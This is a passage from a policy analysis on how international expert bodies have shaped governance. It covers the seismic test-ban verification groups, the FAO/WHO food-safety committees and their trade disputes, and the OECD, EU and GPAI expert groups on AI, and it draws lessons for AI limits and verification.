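The Group also left the most political judgement to governments. Under its plan, every country would have access to all the data and decide for itself whether somebody had tested a bomb (Romney, Campanella and colleagues, 1986, *Planning and Conducting an International Seismic Data Exchange Experiment*). Soviet and American seismologists could therefore agree on how to measure a tremor without agreeing on what had caused it.

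### Three technical tests

The Group tried out its ideas in three worldwide tests, mostly using natural earthquakes.

| | 1984 | 1991 | 1995–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data exchanged | Basic readings, such as a signal's arrival time and strength | Readings and parts of the recorded waveforms | Continuous recordings from the main stations, and others on request |
| Participation | 75 stations in 37 countries | 60 stations in 34 countries | 133 stations, with 60 countries taking part by the end |
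| Data centres | Moscow, Stockholm and the Washington area | The same three and Canberra | One, near Washington |
| Main result | Equipment and procedures needed standardising | The final system should have a single centre | A prototype for the treaty's monitoring system |

In 1984 participants sent their readings, a few numbers that an analyst had extracted from each recording, over the network that national weather services use to exchange data. The full waveform lets others check the analyst's work, but the Soviet Union had been reluctant to share more than readings. In July 1986, the year after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, the Soviet ambassador proposed exchanging waveforms as well. *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, describes this as a radical change in atmosphere. All three worked at NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology institute closely involved in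 the Group.

The second test ran for 42 days in the spring of 1991. In its preliminary results, the Conference on Disarmament (1991) reported that about 20 per cent of the 65,000 signal detections had arrived late. Analysts could match fewer than half of the reported signals to an event. About half the stations were in or around Europe, where they recorded many quarry blasts, and very few stations were in Africa or South America.

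The most important finding was that only about 40 per cent of the events in the final lists had been identified by all four data centres. The Group had proposed several centres in 1987, but after the test it decided there should be just one. With several, a government accused of testing a bomb could have pointed to whichever centre had missed the explosion. A literature review would probably not have revealed this problem, since nobody had run such a system before.

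In January 1995 the Group began full operation of a prototype that its builders could correct before handing it over. The data centre had about 50 full-time staff and cost the United States an estimated $30 million a year. Its bulletins listed 99,212 events over five years. When the centre closed in 2000, the United States gave its working software to the test-ban organisation in Vienna. Several of the analysts and many of the Group's members went on to work for the new organisation or advise it as delegates, so it also gained people who knew how to run the system.

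### Whether the experts made a difference to the 1996 treaty

The Conference on Disarmament negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty between 1994 and 1996. Under its negotiating mandate, which the Acronym Institute reproduces, delegates had to take the Group's work into account. They drew most of the treaty's 50 primary seismic stations from those in the third test. They also asked the Group to propose a network of auxiliary stations and adopted the proposal with slight changes.

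The other monitoring technologies offer a rough comparison. Ringdal (1996), the Group's scientific secretary, considered seismic monitoring the most developed of the treaty's four methods, largely because of the Group. Few countries had shared their knowledge of the other three, which detect radioactive material, underwater sound and very low-frequency sound in the air, and experts had to spend part of the negotiations working out what these methods could do. Delegates rejected a dedicated satellite system, mainly because of its price.

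The treaty's negotiators still included all three of the less developed methods, with 151 stations between them. So a technology did not need twenty years of joint preparation to be included. But the designers modelled these networks on the seismic one, and it is unclear how well they would have done without that model.

The timing of the test-ban treaty depended on politics. By the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as governments had demanded in 1963, yet negotiations did not start for another quarter of a century. They became possible after the Cold War, when the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1990 and the United States in 1992. The Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996) recounts that the first chair tried to finish the negotiations before a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the spring of 1995. Instead, negotiators ended the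 first year with a 95-page draft containing more than a thousand pairs of brackets around disputed text.

The Group's work mattered because the political opportunity was brief. The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty in September 1996, by 158 votes to 3. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. If negotiators had needed several more years to design a monitoring system, they might have missed their chance. They might also have settled for weak verification, since the 1963 treaty had none.

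The treaty is still not in force thirty years later. It requires ratification by 44 named countries, and eight of them had not ratified it by 2021, according to Ringdal and colleagues' history. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Until the treaty enters into force, its organisation cannot carry out on-site inspections, the final step in resolving a suspicious event.

The network operates anyway. By 2021 the organisation had certified 303 of the 337 planned facilities, and the system had detected all six North Korean nuclear tests. North Korea had never signed the treaty, and the near-certainty of detection did not stop it from testing. In the 25 years after the treaty's adoption, only India, Pakistan and North Korea tested nuclear weapons. The major powers had stopped testing before the network existed, so it cannot explain why they stopped. It may help explain why they did not resume,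 because each could be fairly confident of detecting another's test. The Group clearly changed the design of the treaty's verification system, but the evidence that it changed how states behaved is much weaker.

### What tools offer that reports do not

Governments can use a model to answer questions that its authors did not anticipate. A delegation that wanted a weaker emissions ceiling could find out how that would affect forests in neighbouring countries, and those countries could work out what they would have to do to make up for it. A report covers only the questions its authors chose, and delegates may have different ones by the time they meet. A shared model also gives delegates something specific to argue about, such as the cost of a filter, although they may still disagree about who should pay for it.

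Monitoring addresses the problem of trust. In the two-country example at the start, each government still needed to be two-thirds sure that the other would hold back, even after a report changed the payoffs. Shared measurements can give them some of that confidence.

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but American officials suspected that some Soviet tests were larger. The rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits seismic waves better than the rock under Nevada, so an explosion there looks bigger from a distance than one of the same size in Nevada. In 1988 each country let the other measure an explosion at its test site. Recordings in Norway of a type of wave that gives more reliable estimates of explosion size were also consistent with Soviet compliance. The controversy then died down, according to Ringdal and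 colleagues.

Both tools depended on quantities that everyone accepted, such as tonnes of sulphur or the magnitude of a tremor. Governments could similarly agree to count AI chips or the computing power used to train a system. But there is no accepted unit for measuring how dangerous a system's capabilities are, so a model like the one used for acid rain cannot calculate the cheapest way to reduce that danger.

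Access to data may be an even greater obstacle. European governments supplied their own emissions figures, and the Soviet Union eventually agreed to share waveforms. Much of the equivalent information about AI belongs to competing companies. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) drew lessons for AI from five security agreements and concluded that effective verification would probably be necessary. They also noted that the United States rejected a verification proposal for the Biological Weapons Convention partly to protect proprietary information.

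Joint work takes time as well. IIASA started its acid rain project in 1983, eleven years before the Oslo protocol, and the Group had existed for more than seventeen years when the test-ban negotiations began. AI would change greatly over such a period. But the Group spent much of its time waiting for politics to change. It held a planning workshop for the third test in November 1993, and the system was running 14 months later. The Group could work this fast because its members already had common data formats, tested equipment and long experience of working together. Governments that have begun joint tests of AI models could gain some of the same experience before they have a treaty to monitor.

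## Food safety committees and the limits they set

In food safety, limits calculated by expert committees enter trade law by a permanent route, whereas governments had to negotiate over the acid rain model's results before any became binding. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization (WHO) jointly run two such committees. The additives committee has met since 1956 and, according to WHO, now also covers contaminants, natural toxicants and veterinary drug residues. The other committee covers pesticide residues. Members serve as individuals, and their conclusions are not subject to government approval.

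Both committees calculate an acceptable daily intake, the amount of a substance that a person can consume every day for life without appreciable risk.

### From a dose to a limit

Toxicologists usually start by giving groups of rats or mice different doses of a substance. They find the highest dose that does no observable harm and divide it by 100. One factor of ten allows for people being more sensitive than animals, and another for some people being more sensitive than others. For the food colouring gardenia blue, Food Safety Magazine reports a no-effect dose of 700 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, which gives an acceptable intake of up to 7 milligrams per kilogram.

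Ractopamine, a feed drug that makes pigs and cattle leaner, was a harder case. It stimulates the heart, and at its first review the additives committee could not find a dose without this effect. Ungemach's *Ractopamine (addendum)* describes the study that later settled the matter for the committee. Six volunteers took single doses of 67, 133, 200, 333 and 597 micrograms per kilogram of body weight, 48 hours apart. Only the lowest dose left all the heart measurements unchanged.

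The committee divided that dose by 10 for differences between people, and by another 5 to protect sensitive individuals and allow for the small sample:

67 ÷ (10 × 5) = 1.34, rounded to 1 microgram per kilogram per day.

A person weighing 60 kilograms can therefore consume 60 micrograms a day. To turn this into limits for meat, the committee assumed that somebody eats half a kilogram of meat and offal every day, all of it containing as much ractopamine as the limits allow.

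| Tissue | Limit (micrograms per kg) | Daily portion | Ractopamine eaten (micrograms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muscle | 10 | 300 g | 3.0 |
| Liver | 40 | 100 g | 4.0 |
| Kidney | 90 | 50 g | 4.5 |
| Fat | 10 | 50 g | 0.5 |
| Total | | 500 g | 12.0 |

The limits cover only the unchanged drug. FAO (2010) puts the total including breakdown products at 50 micrograms, or 84 per cent of the allowance. A later estimate based on typical residues was 9 micrograms.

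The inputs to this calculation are open to dispute. China objected in 2009 that its consumers also eat lungs, stomachs and intestines, which the standard diet leaves out. In one of the three studies it submitted, residues in pigs' lungs were higher than in liver or kidney and were still detectable after nine days. The European Food Safety Authority rejected the human study as a basis for any acceptable intake because it was not double-blind and researchers had designed it as a preliminary trial to choose doses for a larger one.

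### From Codex to trade law

The experts only recommend limits. Government delegates adopt them in the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which FAO and WHO also run. Codex standards are voluntary, and a British minister told Parliament in 1995 that Codex residue limits "are not binding" (Hansard, 1995). But the World Trade Organization (WTO) had opened that January, and its food safety agreement gave the limits a new legal role.

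Under Article 3 of the WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* (SPS Agreement), a national rule is presumed lawful if it conforms to an international standard. A government may set a stricter rule if it has a scientific justification. If the government loses a dispute over the rule and keeps it anyway, the country that complained can retaliate with tariffs.

This arrangement puts pressure almost entirely on strict governments. Exporters complain about rules that keep their products out, but nobody has a commercial reason to sue a country whose import rules are too lax.

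Most limits cause no dispute. At its 2012 session, the commission adopted more than 270 limits for 19 pesticides and over 150 provisions on additives, according to USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012). Many countries base their own laws on Codex standards, so the committees regularly reach the third level of influence, a changed decision. Without them, governments that have few toxicologists would probably copy American or European limits. The few famous disputes show how far governments can rely on a number set by experts.

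### The beef hormone dispute

The European Union has banned growth hormones for livestock since 1988, and the ban covers imported meat. The additives committee had found the hormones safe when farmers used them properly. In July 1995, European countries asked the Codex Alimentarius Commission to postpone its decision on limits for five hormones and lost by 31 votes to 28. The commission then adopted the limits by 33 votes to 29, with seven abstentions, according to its report of the session. The United States had requested a secret ballot, which the European observer called regrettable.

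The United States and Canada challenged the EU's ban on hormone-treated beef at the WTO in 1996. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled in January 1998 that countries must base their rules on international standards but need not conform to them, according to the WTO's summary of *EC – Hormones*. The EU could therefore aim for more protection than Codex offered, but it still lost because it had not based the ban on an adequate risk assessment.

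The EU kept the ban anyway. In 1999 the WTO authorised the United States to retaliate, and the United States put duties of 100 per cent on European goods worth $116.8 million a year (USTR's *Measures concerning meat and meat products (hormones)*). Canada received permission to retaliate for C$11.3 million. A settlement in 2009 gave exporters a larger quota for beef from untreated cattle but left the ban in place.

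Expert clearance of the hormones helped win a court case and justify tariffs without changing European policy. European governments raised scientific doubts, but they were also answering to consumers who did not want hormones in their meat at any dose, an objection that a safety limit does not address.

### The ractopamine vote

Codex could not agree on ractopamine in 2010 or 2011, even after a group of 11 members, including the United States, China and the EU, tried to find a compromise. American officials complained in 2011 that "political considerations should not cloud the decisions" of a food safety authority (USTR).

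In July 2012 Ghana asked for a vote. This time it was the EU that wanted a secret ballot, and delegates agreed by 92 votes to 41. They then decided by 68 to 64 to vote on the limits, and adopted them by 69 to 67, with seven abstentions.

The American delegation reported that the opposition was "primarily based on non-scientific issues". The EU still had doubts about safety, and argued in the European Commission's *Statement by the EU on ractopamine* (2012) that universal standards need universal acceptance. The EU's criticism of the six-person study was reasonable. But it had banned this class of drugs for fattening animals in 1996, long before EFSA reviewed the study, so a better trial would probably not have changed its vote.

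Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork* called the result a big win for American, Brazilian and Canadian trade interests because it made foreign bans easier to challenge. Within weeks, Taiwan allowed ractopamine in imported beef up to the Codex limit, although the United States had been pressing it to do so for years. But Russia began to block meat from treated animals that winter. China kept its ban despite the Codex limit, and in 2019 the American meat company Tyson and the American arm of Brazil's JBS announced that they would stop accepting pigs raised on ractopamine so that they could sell pork there.

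Governments have also fought over which drugs the experts should examine. When members proposed an evaluation of another growth promoter, zilpaterol, the EU objected that this would waste time because the EU would block consensus on any limit. FAO's lawyer advised in 2012 that the drug should go on the list like any other that met the criteria. Codex adopted limits for it in 2023, by 88 votes to 49 (Food Safety News' *Codex adopts standards on E. coli, remote audits and growth promoter* (2023)). Codex also considered limits for a hormone that raises milk production in 1995 but did not adopt them, and it failed to agree on them again twenty years later, after a third expert assessment (DairyReporter's *Consensus not reached by Codex on rBST standard* (2015)).

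### Two verdicts on glyphosate

In March 2015, WHO's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classified the weedkiller glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". In May 2016, the pesticide committee concluded that it was "unlikely to pose a carcinogenic risk to humans from exposure through the diet". Newspapers reported a contradiction within WHO while European governments were deciding whether to renew glyphosate's licence.

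The two verdicts on glyphosate could both be correct, because the two bodies assessed different things. IARC judges hazard, which is whether a substance can cause cancer at some level of exposure, while the pesticide committee judges risk, which is the likelihood of harm at the doses people actually get. For example, IARC puts processed meat in the same top category as tobacco because the evidence that each causes cancer is strong, although smoking kills far more people. WHO (2016) describes hazard classification as the first step in a risk assessment. IARC also considered people who spray glyphosate for a living, whereas the committee's verdict covered only residues in food.

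This explanation is sound but incomplete, because scientists also disagreed about the hazard itself. EFSA's *Glyphosate* reports that all but one of the experts from EU member states found that neither human nor animal studies showed that glyphosate causes cancer. The groups also used different evidence. According to Chemistry World's *UN and WHO panel conclude the herbicide glyphosate is 'unlikely' to cause*, IARC used published studies, while the pesticide committee also used unpublished ones.

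GMWatch, a campaign group, argued that glyphosate should not be sold in Europe because EU law bars carcinogenic pesticides, with few exceptions, whatever the dose in food. But the law relies on the EU's own classification, and EU agencies did not classify glyphosate as a carcinogen. The EU renewed glyphosate's licence in 2017 and again in 2023.

IARC had more effect in the United States. California must list substances that IARC considers carcinogenic, and it added glyphosate in 2017, though federal courts blocked the warning labels. Tens of thousands of people with cancer sued the manufacturer, Monsanto. Bayer, which had bought Monsanto, agreed in 2020 to pay about $10 billion to settle most of the claims. The lawsuits probably would not have reached that scale without IARC's classification. Although the classification has no force in international law, it cost Bayer more than the hormone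 ruling cost the EU.

### Company data and undisclosed interests

FAO's ractopamine volume warns that most of its evaluations rest on "unpublished proprietary data". Even the study of six volunteers was an unpublished report submitted by the drug's manufacturer, Elanco. Companies supply the data because regulators make them pay for safety tests, and few others would fund a two-year study of rats. Because the data are unpublished, outside scientists cannot check the most important evidence.

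Using only published studies has a drawback too. Reuters reported in 2017 that the chair of IARC's glyphosate group had known of unpublished data from a large study of American farmers that showed no link with cancer. IARC's rules excluded the data, and the chair testified that including them would have made IARC less likely to classify glyphosate as probably carcinogenic. Making companies publish what they submit would be better. The EU has required this for new applications since 2021, partly in response to a petition about glyphosate with more than a million signatures.

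Experts' ties to industry have also caused controversy. An inquiry for WHO found in 2000 that a paid consultant to the tobacco industry had taken part in the pesticide committee's work on fungicides used on tobacco. In 2016, critics pointed out that the chair of the glyphosate meeting also held a post at an institute that received funding from pesticide companies, as EcoWatch's *UN Says Glyphosate 'Unlikely' to Cause Cancer* reported. The chair replied that the post was unpaid.

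In 1995, Codex asked FAO and WHO for more openness about how they chose experts, what interests the experts declared and which regions they came from. WHO now collects declarations of interest and publishes members' names and biographies for comment before meetings. These measures help with experts' personal conflicts of interest, but not with the committees' dependence on company data.

The hormone dispute returned to the WTO in 2008. The Appellate Body ruled that a panel had been unfair to the EU by consulting two scientists who had worked on the additives committee's hormone assessments, because they would have been judging their own work. According to the University of Reading (2008), the EU also took the ruling to mean that WTO members could challenge the science behind an international standard.

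The committees have also improved their method. A no-effect dose depends on which doses the researchers tested, and a small study is more likely to miss an effect, which makes the substance look safer. The Committee on Toxicity, which advises the British government, describes newer approaches that model how harm rises with dose.

### What comparable limits for AI would require

When an expert committee's conclusions have legal effect, governments have a reason to take them seriously, because they can lose a legal case over them. For the same reason, governments may try to delay the conclusions, vote on them according to trade interests, and fight over who the experts are and what they may study. An AI committee whose limits could keep products out of a market would face these pressures from the start.

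A similar committee for AI would also need something to measure. Expert groups on AI have often supplied definitions and principles, but an inspector cannot use these to determine when a system has exceeded a limit. Researchers could give some novices an AI system and others only a search engine, then test both groups on a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory task. The most capable system that gave no measurable help would be the closest equivalent of a no-effect dose. But the committee could not divide that system's test score by 50 to set a safe limit, because nobody knows how danger changes with the score. Developers would also have the old incentive to run trials too small to detect an effect. To avoid repeating the confusion over glyphosate, the committee would have to make clear whether it was judging what a system could do if misused or what it was likely to do with its safeguards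 in place.

A legal route already exists in part. The WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade gives international standards a similar presumption, according to a seminar presentation from Japan's agriculture ministry, MAFF. *International Food Standards under WTO Law* (de Amstalden, 2014) discusses the role of standards bodies such as ISO in trade disputes. But the agreement covers goods, and most people use AI as an online service. It also protects exporters from rules that are too strict, whereas governments worried about dangerous AI would want protection from rules that are too weak. They would need a treaty that made market access depend on meeting the limit, more like the trade restrictions in the ozone agreement.

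Delay would be another problem. Codex adopted the ractopamine limits eight years after the experts calculated them. The experts can be more flexible. In June 2026, the additives committee set temporary intakes for two sweeteners, including monk fruit extract (Food Safety Magazine (2026)). An AI committee would probably have to make all its limits temporary and set a date by which it must test newer systems and either renew or replace each limit.

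## The OECD, EU and GPAI expert groups on AI, 2018 to 2024

Of the first three international expert groups on AI, the OECD's and the EU's drafted principles, and parts of their wording reached official texts within months. The third, the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), had larger ambitions and lasted longer, but mostly produced reports that attracted little attention. None of the three calculated limits of the kind that food safety committees set.

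| | OECD expert group | EU High-Level Expert Group | GPAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2018–2019 | 2018–2020 | 2020–2024 |
| Who asked | The OECD's digital policy committee | The European Commission | Canada and France, then 13 other founding members |
| Output | Draft principles and a definition of AI | Ethics guidelines, policy recommendations and a checklist | Working group reports and some practical tools |
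| Who approved it | Governments, after negotiating the final text | The experts, by consensus | The experts |
| Decision it fed | A recommendation planned for 2019 | The Commission's new AI policy | None in particular |

### The OECD group and its principles

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) develops policy standards for its mostly wealthy member countries. In May 2018 its digital policy committee agreed to form an expert group on AI. The committee already planned to turn the group's work into a formal recommendation in 2019, according to the OECD's background to the text. More than 50 experts worked on it between September 2018 and February 2019. Wyckoff (2019), in *AI at the OECD*, lists the resulting five principles, four recommendations for national policy and one for international cooperation. Under the principles, AI should benefit people and the planet,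 respect human rights, and be transparent and safe, and the organisations behind it should be accountable.

Ministers adopted the OECD AI Principles on 22 May 2019. Six other countries adopted them alongside the OECD's 36 members (Smuha, *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, 2019). On 9 June, the G20's trade and digital ministers backed the principles (Informa Connect, *OECD Recommendation and G20 Ministerial Statement on Artificial Intelligence*, 2019). G20 leaders endorsed their own version later that month. The G20 includes China and Russia, which had taken no part in the OECD's work.

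The OECD would probably have adopted some set of AI principles in 2019 without its expert group, because the recommendation was already planned and other lists of principles were available to copy. The G20 might also have adopted something, because Japan, its host that year, had been promoting international discussion of AI since a G7 meeting in 2016. The experts' contribution was to the content, but their influence is hard to separate from that of governments. The OECD process included government representatives as well as independent experts, and the European Commission was a member of the group. Some governments therefore adopted a text that their own officials had helped to write.

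### One definition in four official texts

The expert group also defined "AI system". A law's definition of the term determines which products the law covers, so companies and governments argue over the details. When the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, it borrowed the OECD's phrase "human-defined objectives" but added a list of programming techniques. Biometric Update's *EU AI Act definition of AI aligns with OECD definition* reported that the European Parliament agreed in March 2023 on a definition that was effectively the OECD's.

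The OECD then revised its definition of an AI system in November 2023, partly to align it with rules under discussion in the EU and Japan. The final AI Act of June 2024 closely follows the revised version, as does the Council of Europe's AI convention, a binding treaty that opened for signature in September 2024. The EU also influenced the OECD, since the Commission's 2021 draft of the Act had listed "content" among an AI system's outputs two years before the OECD did.

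The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes AI in a way that has much in common with these definitions. The table also includes the EU expert group's separate 2019 definition, as quoted in the European Audiovisual Observatory's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*.

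| Text | Objectives | What the system does | Human design or autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "human-defined objectives" | "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" |
| EU expert group, 2019 | "a complex goal" | "perceiving their environment" and "deciding the best action(s)" | "designed by humans" |
| OECD, 2023 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | "infers" how to generate outputs, now including "content" | Systems "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness" |
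| AI Act, 2024 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | The same as the OECD in 2023 | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" |
| UN Panel, 2026 | No mention | "perceive, learn and act" | "varying degrees of autonomy and adaptiveness" |

The OECD gave technical reasons for its changes. It dropped "human-defined" because a system can acquire objectives that no developer wrote down. ChatGPT, for example, gets its objectives partly from imitating human text and partly from human feedback on its answers. The OECD added "content" to make clear that the principles apply to systems that generate text and images. It added "adaptiveness" to refer to systems that keep changing after release, such as voice recognition that adjusts to its user.

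Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, sees a harmful trend in these revisions. The OECD's 2019 definition pointed to developers twice, through the words "human-defined" and "designed". The 2023 revision removed both, the AI Act restored "designed", and the UN Panel removed it again, along with any mention of objectives. Salvaggio also objects to the Panel's statement that AI systems learn from "experience represented by data", which in his view makes them sound like people. He fears that governments relying on the report will focus on what systems do and neglect the companies that decide how to build them.

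Salvaggio is right that the Panel's wording is the loosest of the five. But in 2019 the EU group had already described AI systems as perceiving and deciding in the same sentence that called them "designed by humans", so a definition can describe AI in those terms and still acknowledge its human designers. Salvaggio partly blames the outlook of Yoshua Bengio, the Panel's co-chair, yet the OECD had removed "human-defined" from its definition almost three years before the Panel reported. The OECD also maintains that an AI system's objectives, even implicit ones, can always be traced back to a human.

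The lack of any mention of human objectives may matter less than he thinks. The AI Act's definition of an AI system doesn't mention them either, but the Act separately defines the companies that supply AI systems and the organisations that use them, and imposes duties on both. His worry would be more serious if a country copied the Panel's wording into a law without such provisions. That would be difficult, since the Panel says only that AI systems "broadly speaking" perceive, learn and act.

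### From the EU's ethics guidelines to the AI Act

The European Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018. Its 52 members came from universities, companies, trade unions and consumer organisations, and they had nine months to write ethics guidelines. They met in person nine times and received more than 500 comments on their draft. The final version, published in April 2019, set out seven requirements for what the group called "trustworthy AI" and included a list of questions to help developers apply them.

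The Commission has about 700 active expert groups and rarely issues a formal policy document about what they write, but it issued one supporting all seven requirements on the day the guidelines came out. Smuha, who coordinated the group for the Commission, finds this unsurprising because the members' varied backgrounds meant that the guidelines already reflected many of the concerns of the Commission's departments. The group also influenced the OECD, which adopted the term "trustworthy AI". The OECD's expert group shared several members with the Commission's.

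In June 2019 the group recommended that the EU consider binding rules for systems that could significantly affect people's lives, including mandatory audits and checks before release. The Commission first responded with a policy paper in February 2020. Two members of the group, Mark Coeckelbergh and Thomas Metzinger, complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts. The Commission proposed the AI Act a year later. According to its impact assessment, the preparatory work began with the creation of the group.

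ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that three members of the group had founded, compared the proposal with the guidelines in *AIA in-depth #3b*. It concluded that the Commission had left out human autonomy, privacy, explainability, non-discrimination, and societal and environmental well-being. Parliament and the member states filled some of these gaps during the negotiations. The strictest rules in the final Act apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants.

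| Requirement in the 2019 guidelines | Form in the final AI Act |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Binding for high-risk systems: people must be able to monitor and stop them |
| Technical robustness and safety | Binding for high-risk systems, including cybersecurity |
| Privacy and data governance | Binding rules on the quality of training data; privacy left mainly to existing law |
| Transparency | Binding instructions and records for high-risk systems; chatbots must identify themselves |
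| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Binding checks for bias in data; inclusive design mostly voluntary |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Mostly voluntary codes of conduct |
| Accountability | Binding documentation, assessment before sale and reports of serious incidents |

The guidelines also appear by name in the preamble to the EU AI Act, where *Recital 27 Principles for trustworthy and ethical AI* describes them as "seven non-binding ethical principles". Legislators made requirements binding mainly where an assessor could check a document, a dataset or a product feature, and there is no agreed test for whether a system is good for society.

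The EU would probably have regulated AI without the group. Ursula von der Leyen promised legislation in July 2019, before she took office as the Commission's president. The Commission could also have taken requirements for safety and documentation from existing EU law on products such as machinery and medical devices. Without the guidelines, though, it might not have chosen human oversight and data governance as headings. The group therefore shaped the Act's wording and probably some of its requirements, but had much less effect on the decision to legislate.

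### The dispute over red lines

Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, called the guidelines the best document in the world on the subject and also accused the technology industry of weakening them. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, a machine learning expert at the retailer Zalando, had the task of defining "red lines", or uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Their list included autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, the use of facial recognition to identify people, and AI systems that conceal what they are.

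Metzinger said that the group's chair, a former Nokia executive, first asked him to remove the word "non-negotiable", and that industry representatives and other members who wanted a "positive vision" then insisted on deleting the term "red lines". The final guidelines list "critical concerns" instead. Metzinger called the result "ethics washing", a debate about ethics that companies use to postpone laws. Companies supplied 23 of the 52 members, and lobbying associations another three. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC also thought that industry dominated the group. She said that the head of Digitaleurope, a technology lobby, had made sure the term "red lines" disappeared. The head of Digitaleurope declined to comment.

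In Smuha's account, by contrast, the group adopted the guidelines by consensus, so no faction could impose its views, and members of the same camp often disagreed on the most controversial points. Each member could have written a dissenting opinion, but all of them signed, including Metzinger. The guidelines still state that some rights cannot be traded against other goals, and that nobody should develop or use a system when no ethically acceptable trade-off exists.

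Another member, who signed as "s.", replied to Metzinger's account in the mailing-list discussion *Articolo What's wrong with "AI ethics" narratives* (Beppe, 2022). This member recalled that the disputed pages were about superintelligence and conscious machines, which nearly everyone in the group took about as seriously as chemtrail conspiracy theories. According to "s.", the group replaced two pages with a footnote, and only a couple of members objected. "S." also denied that anyone had interfered with the group's work, and said that politicians had adopted only a small part of its recommendations.

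The two men may have been describing different deletions. Metzinger's list covered weapons and citizen scoring as well as long-term risks, and nobody disputes that the words "red lines" were removed. The consensus rule is also a weaker defence than Smuha suggests. It stopped companies from inserting text that others opposed, but it gave any determined member a way to remove text, as line-by-line approval does for governments in the climate panel.

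Industry pressure explains the loss of the section on long-term risks less well, because the two people who threatened to leave over the section were academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi. However, *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* reports that Floridi had extensive funding ties to large technology companies. According to the footnote that replaced the section, many members considered such risks "unrealistic". Seven years later the UN Panel, of which Coeckelbergh is also a member, warned that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems were lacking. The 2019 consensus left governments with almost no guidance on a question that later experts treated as urgent.

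Some of the other red lines reappeared later. The group called for a ban on mass scoring of individuals in its policy recommendations, only two months after the guidelines were published. The AI Act bans certain kinds of social scoring and restricts the police's use of live facial recognition, and these rules have applied since February 2025. The Act does not cover autonomous weapons because it exempts military uses. Removing the words from the guidelines therefore did not prevent binding law, though it may have delayed it. Klöver and Fanta note that the group had suspended its discussion of legislation in November 2018 to finish the guidelines on time, which suited companies that wanted no new rules.

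### GPAI, the first attempt at an "IPCC for AI"

In 2018 Canada and France proposed an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, modelled on the IPCC. The United States blocked agreement at the G7 summit in Biarritz in 2019, and negotiations moved to the OECD. According to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), the United States joined in 2020 partly to shape the new body and build a coalition to isolate China. The name was changed to the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) because the Trump administration wanted no association with the climate panel.

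GPAI began on 15 June 2020 with 14 countries and the EU. Its experts worked in four groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation (OECD's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026)). A council of governments set the general direction, and the OECD hosted the secretariat. But research centres in Montreal and Paris organised the experts' work, which gave the two founding countries, Canada and France, most of the control.

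The data governance group published a first version of its framework in November 2020 (*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report*, 2021). In 2023 a project on social media proposed that companies release powerful text and image generators only with a tool for detecting their output. The AI Act later required providers to make generated content detectable, although many others were asking for similar rules by then. Brookings judges that GPAI produced few useful outputs. GPAI had existed for more than three years when Suleyman and Schmidt called for an IPCC for AI.

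GPAI's weakness has several possible explanations, and comparing it with the other two groups provides a rough test of each. Limited membership is the least convincing. China belonged to neither GPAI nor the OECD, yet it endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's within weeks of their adoption. GPAI also grew from 15 to 29 members in four years without becoming noticeably more influential.

Funding mattered more. GPAI had promised members that contributions would be small or voluntary, and foreign governments found it nearly impossible to give money to centres run by Canada and France. Staff left frequently as a result. Brookings estimates that a new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. Yet the members of the EU group were reportedly unpaid and wrote influential guidelines in nine months. A shortage of money may have harmed GPAI more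 because governments wanted practical tools from it, which take longer to build than guidelines and need maintenance.

Overlap with the OECD also hurt GPAI, although shared members had helped the EU and OECD groups reach compatible principles. GPAI had to compete for experts with the OECD, which could put their work in front of a committee of governments. The OECD's own experts produced a revised definition of AI systems, a way of classifying them and a method for tracking incidents, so specialists who wanted to influence policy had good reason to go there.

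The explanation that best fits the three cases is that GPAI's reports had no pending decision to inform. Its experts expected to recommend policy, but the United States and some large European countries insisted from the outset that other bodies would make policy and that GPAI should help put it into practice. No government had to respond to a GPAI report by any date. By contrast, the OECD group wrote for a planned recommendation, and the EU group wrote for a Commission that had to work out its policy. However, this compares only three groups, which differed in many other ways, and most of the evidence about GPAI's internal problems comes from an essay that favoured the OECD's approach.

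In July 2024 GPAI's members agreed to merge it into a joint partnership with the OECD that kept the GPAI name. The OECD's *Future of GPAI and the GPAI Secretariat* (2024) lists lower costs and less duplication among the reasons. All 44 countries take part as equals, and two more joined in February 2026. The three research centres, which by then included one in Tokyo, still depend on their own governments for money (*Two global AI initiatives merge, aim to involve more developing countries* (2024)).

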